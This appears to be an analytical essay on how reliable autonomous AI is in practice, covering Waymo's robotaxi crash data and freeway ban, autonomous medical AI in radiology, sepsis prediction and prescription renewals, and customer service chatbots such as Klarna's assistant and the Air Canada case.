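By June 2024 Waymo had driven 22 million rider-only miles (miles on public roads with no human driver in the car). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data. That is a twelvefold increase, or a doubling about every six and a half months. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million for the end of March, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in the next three months, more than twice their total up to mid-2024.

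Waymo's rides grew more slowly in 2026. The company gave more than 400,000 a week in February and more than half a million in November, a rise of roughly a quarter in nine months, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In May, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo planned to reach a million a week by the end of the year. With six weeks left it was about halfway there, so it was still setting its targets too early, even with a working product.

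Other companies are further behind or publish less:

- Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported about 250,000 rides a week with nobody at the wheel at the end of October 2025.
- Tesla opened a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It began removing that employee from some cars in January 2026.
- Zoox began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, in vehicles with no steering wheel.

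Many companies have given up. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and described Waymo as the only self-driving company in the state with a permit to deploy its cars. Pessimism in 2022 about a typical self-driving company has probably proved correct. The case against the pessimists rests mostly on Waymo, and so does the safety evidence, because American companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage and only Waymo does.

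### How safe Waymo's cars are

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo needs a human crash rate for the same kind of driving. Its researchers start with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where the cars run. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road the comparison covers, which leaves out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

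The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts its crashes per car, so it has to count human crashes the same way. Using the lower human rate would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

The table covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault, and some are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

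| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The biggest gain was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. The gain was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of an expected 169. Those 88 make up almost half of all their injury crashes, though the figures don't separate a Waymo running into the car ahead from another car running into a Waymo.

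The 82% reduction remains large when the assumptions change. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would still be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. This addresses the objection critics sometimes raise that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure.

The human benchmark includes impaired drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for alert drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If alert drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

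The 95% figure is less certain because it depends on about three crashes. It is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is impressive even at the low end.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the totals. A rough check is to subtract the March totals from the June ones, the two most recent sets. That leaves about 28 injury crashes in three months, where human drivers would have had about 162. Allowing for rounding, that is 80% to 86% fewer, so the recent software seems about as good as the long-run average.

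A study from outside the company reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, many of which described trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the software wasn't driving, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

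Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures comes from counting different crashes, and part may come from the extra weight Waymo gives to dangerous districts.

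The IIHS study used an independent method, but it relied on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet.

An 82% reduction makes the cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on this measure. That is slightly more than the factor of about five that people in China and South Korea implicitly wanted in Liu and colleagues' study, although that study was about deaths. Reimer wants a larger improvement, and told Sataua that if robotaxis are going to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". So far Waymo has gained about three quarters of a nine over human drivers for injuries and 1.3 nines for serious injuries.

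### Why deaths remain unsettled

Human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. That is too few for a comparison, and Waymo doesn't publish one. Waymo's count of about three crashes with a serious injury or worse includes any fatal ones, so it has probably had no more than three fatal crashes.

If there were no deaths, the rule of three only just excludes a death rate higher than the human one. If there were three deaths, the true rate could be from a fifth to about three times the human rate. These figures are rough because the national rate also covers freeways and country roads.

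At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could prove by around the end of 2027 that its cars are safer than human drivers if they have 80% fewer deaths. If they have only 20% fewer, it would take more than 50 years.

Waymo has tried to get an earlier answer by simulating fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat human errors such as speeding or driving drunk, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

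### The freeway ban

None of these figures cover freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of testing, and problems started five months later.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or putting too much priority on avoiding other hazards.

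Waymo paused freeway rides across the country, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (21 May 2026). After an incident in which sirens sounded behind the car, one passenger wrote online that they "felt utterly helpless", SFist reported.

In June the company recalled 3,871 cars. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Every car had the update by 29 June. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and rides gradually resumed from late July.

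The fix didn't work well enough. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

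California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the DMV's spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the corrective measures taken after May had not stopped the incidents. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

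On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's signal, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned closed lanes and still had no final fix at the end of the month. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for a decision.

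Waymo says nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents and no car hit anything, but eleven incidents are too few to show that collisions are rare. The record is consistent with a collision in as many as one in four such incidents, and the people in a closed lane are often workers on foot.

The company also said in May that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, eleven failures in 40 days would be about one in 36,000, or more than four nines. But most of those zones are probably on city streets. If one in a hundred is a freeway closure, the failure rate on those closures is about one in 360. Freeway workers' safety depends on the rate for freeway closures, so the DMV's decision seems reasonable.

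Freeway closures are also fairly ordinary events, so these failures are hard to blame on the long tail alone. Waymo describes the circumstances as unusual, and closures do vary in layout. But the June update targeted this exact problem, and the incidents still recurred at a similar pace, with 13 in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, when the fleet was somewhat larger.

Waymo's problems with school buses followed the same pattern. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo updated the software that November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations happened after it, Claims Journal reported.

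### When a whole fleet fails at once

Twelve of the 13 freeway incidents in spring happened on two dates. One would expect such clustering when every car runs the same software, because if one car misreads a row of cones, the cars behind it probably will too. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but they rarely all make the same one on the same night.

The clearest case came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other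 drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Remote help is cheap because cars normally need it at different times, so a small team can serve many of them. Suppose 500 cars each need 20 seconds of help an hour. That keeps about three people busy, so a team of ten has plenty of slack. If a power cut raises the number of requests tenfold, the work needs 28 people, and the queue grows until the power returns. The real outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire.

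Crash statistics capture little of the harm from stalled driverless cars, because a car that blocks an ambulance adds nothing to the injury count unless somebody hits it. The harm also grows faster than the number of stalled cars, since traffic can get around one stalled car but not one at every junction.

Floods have also caused problems across Waymo's fleet. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected water across a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and kept them away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Despite these restrictions, several cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta a month later. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in six cities.

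A large advantage of shared software is that one repair reaches every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks in June, and nobody could retrain 4,000 taxi drivers that fast. But a regulator can stop the whole fleet with one order, as California did to Cruise in 2023 and to Waymo's freeway service in 2026.

### How the claims have held up

The claim that driving needs human-level intelligence looks wrong for city streets. Waymo's cars can't do most of what a person can, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because the cars pass some of their hardest judgements to remote human agents. There are so few agents that the cars must make nearly all decisions themselves, but the power cut showed that the cars run into trouble when the agents can't keep up.

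Robotaxis have already moved beyond pilot projects. Waymo expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco in 2022 and to Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS. Riders there choose their own pick-up and drop-off points, which Brooks had not expected before 2032. He has since objected that "self-driving" used to mean a car that needed no human input at all, whereas people help today's cars remotely. He is right that the meaning has shifted, but his prediction was about a taxi service, and passengers can now use one. On any ordinary reading, he was too pessimistic by about eight years or more.

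The pessimists were wrong about injuries on city streets, where two analyses using different methods both found a reduction of just over 80%. Koopman's long tail of rare cases still seems to be real, but it has mostly resulted in cars in floodwater, closed lanes and the path of school buses, and seldom in injuries. A car that drives cautiously can apparently encounter many situations it doesn't interpret correctly without hurting anyone. It is not known whether this is also true at freeway speeds, or what the death rate is.

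Levandowski's joke about revenue is out of date. If a ride costs $20 on average, half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year, or $116,000 per car. That doesn't make the business profitable, and Karpathy's doubt about the economics is still unresolved. The number of rides per car matters more than the cost of remote agents. Waymo's fleet averaged about 19 rides per car per day in February and about 16 in November, if every recalled car was in service.

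The pessimists have been right so far that the cars would not work everywhere. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo runs, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its areas before it paused them all. None of the five areas covered by its safety figures gets much snow. Brooks also predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028, and with about a year to go, that prediction looks likely to hold.

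## Medicine: from reading scans to acting on them

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The article's author, a young doctor, knew a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

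Ten years later, radiologists are in demand and well paid. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 that year, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Official projections show employment in radiology growing by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The San Francisco Bay Area alone is also short of 600 of the technologists who operate the scanners, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

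Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon. He still thinks the direction was right, and that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates the forecast, that AI would do the diagnostic task without people, from the advice to stop training radiologists. The job figures show that the advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about the forecast, because a profession can grow while software takes over part of its work.

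### From the test set to the ward

Two studies from around 2020 show that a medical AI can do well in its developer's tests but badly in use. The first concerned sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In 2018 the medical records company Epic released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

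Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. At other hospitals the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, even though a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

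Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. When the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, about twice the original's share.

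Most of its alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed it. Out of 1,000 such patients, 18 would have sepsis and the model would catch 11 of them. It would also wrongly flag 39 of the others, even though that is only 4% of them.

This is good enough to prompt a nurse to look at a patient. When the model was right, its first alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But if software automatically started treatment in response to these alerts, it would treat roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for every one who had it. Hospitals have also been slow to replace the older model, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025.

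The second study followed a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In its first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Many nurses took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken. The system referred patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

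Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, so selective prediction was working as designed, but the rejections burdened patients and nurses. The problem was fixable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who reviewed the same images caught 84.8%.

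### Rare diseases and unfamiliar patients

A medical AI can have excellent average accuracy and still be bad at finding a rare disease. Suppose a disease shows up in one chest X-ray in 100,000. A study of 1.3 million X-rays, about as large as such studies get, would contain roughly 13 cases. If the software found all 13, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in five, at 95% confidence. Developers also struggle to find enough cases for training.

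Scanners and patients also vary between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, even though both had tuned the model to their own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that some studies have found lower sensitivity in patients from ethnic minorities. They also warn that accuracy can drift after installation, when a hospital buys new equipment or its patients change.

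An image doesn't always contain enough information for a decision. In Nash and colleagues' example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tried fully automated chest X-ray reports, but according to its supplier Oxipit, this was premature because the software couldn't take enough of the clinical context into account. The hospital switched to sorting normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

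### When the alternative is no screening

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis on its own, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy in ordinary doctors' offices, and no clinician interprets the result. In the trial behind the decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It caught about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease, above the preset minimum of 85%, and cleared about 90% of the rest, above the minimum of 82.5%.

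A sensitivity of 87% is below one nine (90%) and would be poor for a machine that replaced an eye specialist. But many people with diabetes don't see an eye specialist every year. Suppose specialists catch 95% of the cases they examine, but only half of patients visit one. Specialists would then find 47.5% of all cases, while a machine that tested everyone at the family doctor's office would find 87%. H in the threshold formula is low here because patients often don't see the specialist whom the machine would replace.

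Errors also do limited damage here. A false alarm means an unnecessary trip to a specialist. There is usually another chance to catch a missed case, because the disease develops slowly and patients are supposed to return every year, although the software may well miss the disease in the same eye again.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

A similar approach in radiology lets software report clearly normal scans and leaves the rest to people. Oxipit's ChestLink, launched in 2022, was the first such product for chest X-rays to get a European CE mark for working autonomously, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year uses it in preventive check-ups for employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

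*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this kind of sorting. The table shows four of them, with the last two columns calculated from the review's counts.

| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal X-rays caught | Cleared as normal | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
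| Visa centres in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 96.2% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Check-ups in Russia | 575,549 | 99.9% | 54.8% | 1 in 1,088 |
| Indian health system | 1,012,851 | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were normal, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. The Danish system missed fewer than one abnormal X-ray in 100, but most of the hospital patients had something wrong with them, so one in 13 of the few X-rays it cleared was abnormal. A buyer who saw only the share of abnormal X-rays missed, or only the share of cleared X-rays that were normal, could easily choose the wrong product.

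The studies also define "normal" differently. Some count an old scar or a harmless variation as abnormal and others don't, which changes the error rate and the amount of work the software can take over. Nash and colleagues want the profession or its regulators to settle a definition before anyone uses the software in Britain. They report that when developers tune the software to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, it recognises only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, so radiologists still have to read many normal scans.

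Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. That seems premature, since the only large study done under real working conditions was their own. They reconstructed most of the counts from published percentages, which may be why that study appears to have had no false alarms in more than 315,000 normal X-rays.

### Mammograms, with and without a radiologist

The best evidence for AI in radiology comes from a trial that kept a radiologist on every case. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists'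 reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers than double reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cases against 93. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly did so. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

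The gain in sensitivity is probably less valuable than it looks. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Still, the trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two on most mammograms.

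In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Vara presents PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany, as the foundation for this. In the study, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. But The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI as an aid to radiologists, who chose when to use it, and did not test the autonomous mode.

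About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so a small share of missed cancers is hard to spot among the cleared cases. Measuring that share also takes years: the MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and finished its two-year follow-up in December 2025. A developer that updates its software every year would release several new versions before learning how many cancers the first one had missed.

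Vara says its algorithm's accuracy was not the main obstacle. Performance can shift when the software is used with new machines, clinics or age groups, so the company built a monitoring system. If the cancer detection rate or other signals move outside set limits, the system returns the site to full radiologist reading. This should catch a large drop in performance, though a rise in interval cancers would take much longer to detect. The autonomous mode is optional, and Vara does not expect any screening programme to adopt it immediately.

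### Prescription renewals in Utah

A 2026 trial in Utah goes beyond reading images by letting an AI decide whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions. The AI, from the company Doctronic, questions patients and can renew about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. State and federal law don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

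Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes the policy as allowing renewals without a clinician's involvement at the time of renewal, but Doctronic's trial started with doctors approving every one. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were still approving every renewal after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the next phase, Doctronic plans to have doctors check 10% of cases.

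In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals, but this count is generous because one approval was enough and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of them.

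Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error would show only that such errors happen less than 1.2% of the time. Refusing too many renewals also does harm, because patients may stop taking drugs they need.

In April Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the trial after it had begun, called for its immediate suspension. The state continued the trial and has since expanded the programme. In October *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported pilots by three more companies, with two large Utah health systems taking part. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the new uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that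 the state has brought in outside evaluators.

### Language models as diagnosticians

General-purpose models have improved quickly at reading scans. In November 2025, *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* reported that specialists diagnosed 86.2% of brain and spine cases correctly, while the best of five models, Google's Gemini 2.0, diagnosed 35%. Those models were already old, and by April 2026 newer ones had reached the standard of Japan's radiology board examination using the images themselves, according to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*.

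Models also write chest X-ray reports that are nearly as good as radiologists'. A 2026 review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a large comparison in which expert readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and judged that 18.5% of the AI's reports missed something, against 17.8% of the radiologists'. In June 2026 the FDA gave a tool of this kind, made by Aidoc, a designation meant to speed up its review, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool.

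None of these studies tests unsupervised use. An examination involves no patients, and the readers in the report comparison were grading drafts. In the trial where 44 doctors in Pakistan consulted ChatGPT, the doctors made the diagnosis. The results show that the models are now strong enough to make an unsupervised trial worth running, but are not a substitute for one.

### What held medical AI back

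Utah's case is close to an experiment on whether law or reliability causes the delay. The state removed the legal barrier, but seven months later doctors were still approving every renewal because nobody yet had enough evidence to let the system work alone, though it may already have been reliable enough.

British regulations require a human to sign off every chest X-ray report, so even perfect software could not work alone. Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and Nash and colleagues cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. A late report by a person can do more harm than a prompt one by slightly less accurate software. The requirement clearly has a downside, although Nash and colleagues want better evidence of safety before anyone changes it.

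Liability is another unsolved problem. The instructions for most radiology software make the doctor responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no doctor saw the scan. Some people want the manufacturer to pay for mistakes, and others want the hospital to pay. Patients are wary too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

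The evidence on payment is weaker. Many American breast radiologists are now paid according to how much work they do, and the breast imaging specialist Wendie Berg has suggested that autonomous AI could therefore change their pay dramatically, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). That gives radiologists a reason to resist autonomous AI, but it doesn't show that resistance has delayed deployment.

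Unreliable software can also fail to save time when a person has to check its output. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University said detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which findings are false, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

Reliability, including the difficulty of proving it, therefore seems to best explain why AI works alone only on narrow tasks such as clearing normal scans. Law explains much of the difference between countries. Neither is needed to explain why radiologists kept their jobs, because they also do other work, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. Suppose a radiologist spends half the day reading scans and AI cuts that time by 44%, as in MASAI. This frees 22% of the day, enough to handle 28% more patients. Demand growing by 4% a year would use up that capacity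 in a little over six years.

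## Customer service: what chatbots took over and what went back to staff

AI can work alone more easily in customer service than in medicine because most errors do little harm. A chatbot that misunderstands a delivery question wastes a few minutes of the customer's time. Only a few contacts, such as disputed payments, can lead to expensive mistakes. Companies could therefore automate part of the work early, and some forecasters concluded that the rest would soon follow.

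### What a wrong answer costs

A customer's message or call reaches the chatbot first. The chatbot looks for an answer in the company's help pages and records. If the company has given it access to accounts, it can also do things such as cancel an order or pay a refund. When it can't help, it passes the customer to a member of staff.

Suppose a contact costs $5 when a person handles it and almost nothing when the bot does. If the bot fails on a simple question, the customer asks a person instead, so the company saves nothing and loses perhaps $2 in goodwill. The bot is worth using if it succeeds more than 29% of the time. But suppose a wrong answer goes unnoticed and costs $200. If staff would never make that mistake, the bot has to be right more than 97.5% of the time to be worth using. A bot that is right 90% of the time saves $4.30 per contact in the first case and loses $15 in the second.

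If only one contact in 50 is the expensive kind, the company would still save about $3.90 per contact by letting the bot handle everything. An agent that succeeds about 80% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did on τ-bench's simulated airline tasks, can therefore be useful in customer service even though it is too unreliable to trust with prescriptions.

The calculation changes if the customer bears the loss. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved a passenger who had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that passengers could apply for the bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled this out. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered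 the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

That is a trivial sum for an airline, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But the decision moved the cost of the error from the passenger to the company, so the company should require a higher success rate. A chatbot can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question.

### Closed contacts and solved problems

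Companies often judge a chatbot by the share of contacts it closes without involving staff. This share can overstate how many problems the chatbot solves, because some customers may have given up or may call again.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company. The bot closes 700 of the contacts and passes 300 to staff. Of those 700 customers, 500 get what they need, 80 give up and 120 come back the next day. The bot closes half of the repeat contacts without solving anything and passes the other half to staff. The company records 1,120 contacts, of which the bot closed 760, or 68%, but the bot solved the problem for only 500 of the 1,000 customers.

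Staff handled 360 contacts instead of 1,000, so the company saves on wages. But 140 customers never got help, and part of the saving came from not helping them. Counting repeat contacts would reveal some of these failures if the company can match a chat to a later phone call from the same person, but it would miss the customers who gave up.

The measure also counts a forgotten password and a disputed payment equally. If the bot handles the quick contacts, it can close two thirds of all contacts while removing much less than two thirds of the work.

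### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about a customer service chatbot. On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant powered by OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. It also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. Every company that Sequoia Capital talked to wanted to know how to get the same thing, according to the investment firm's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*.

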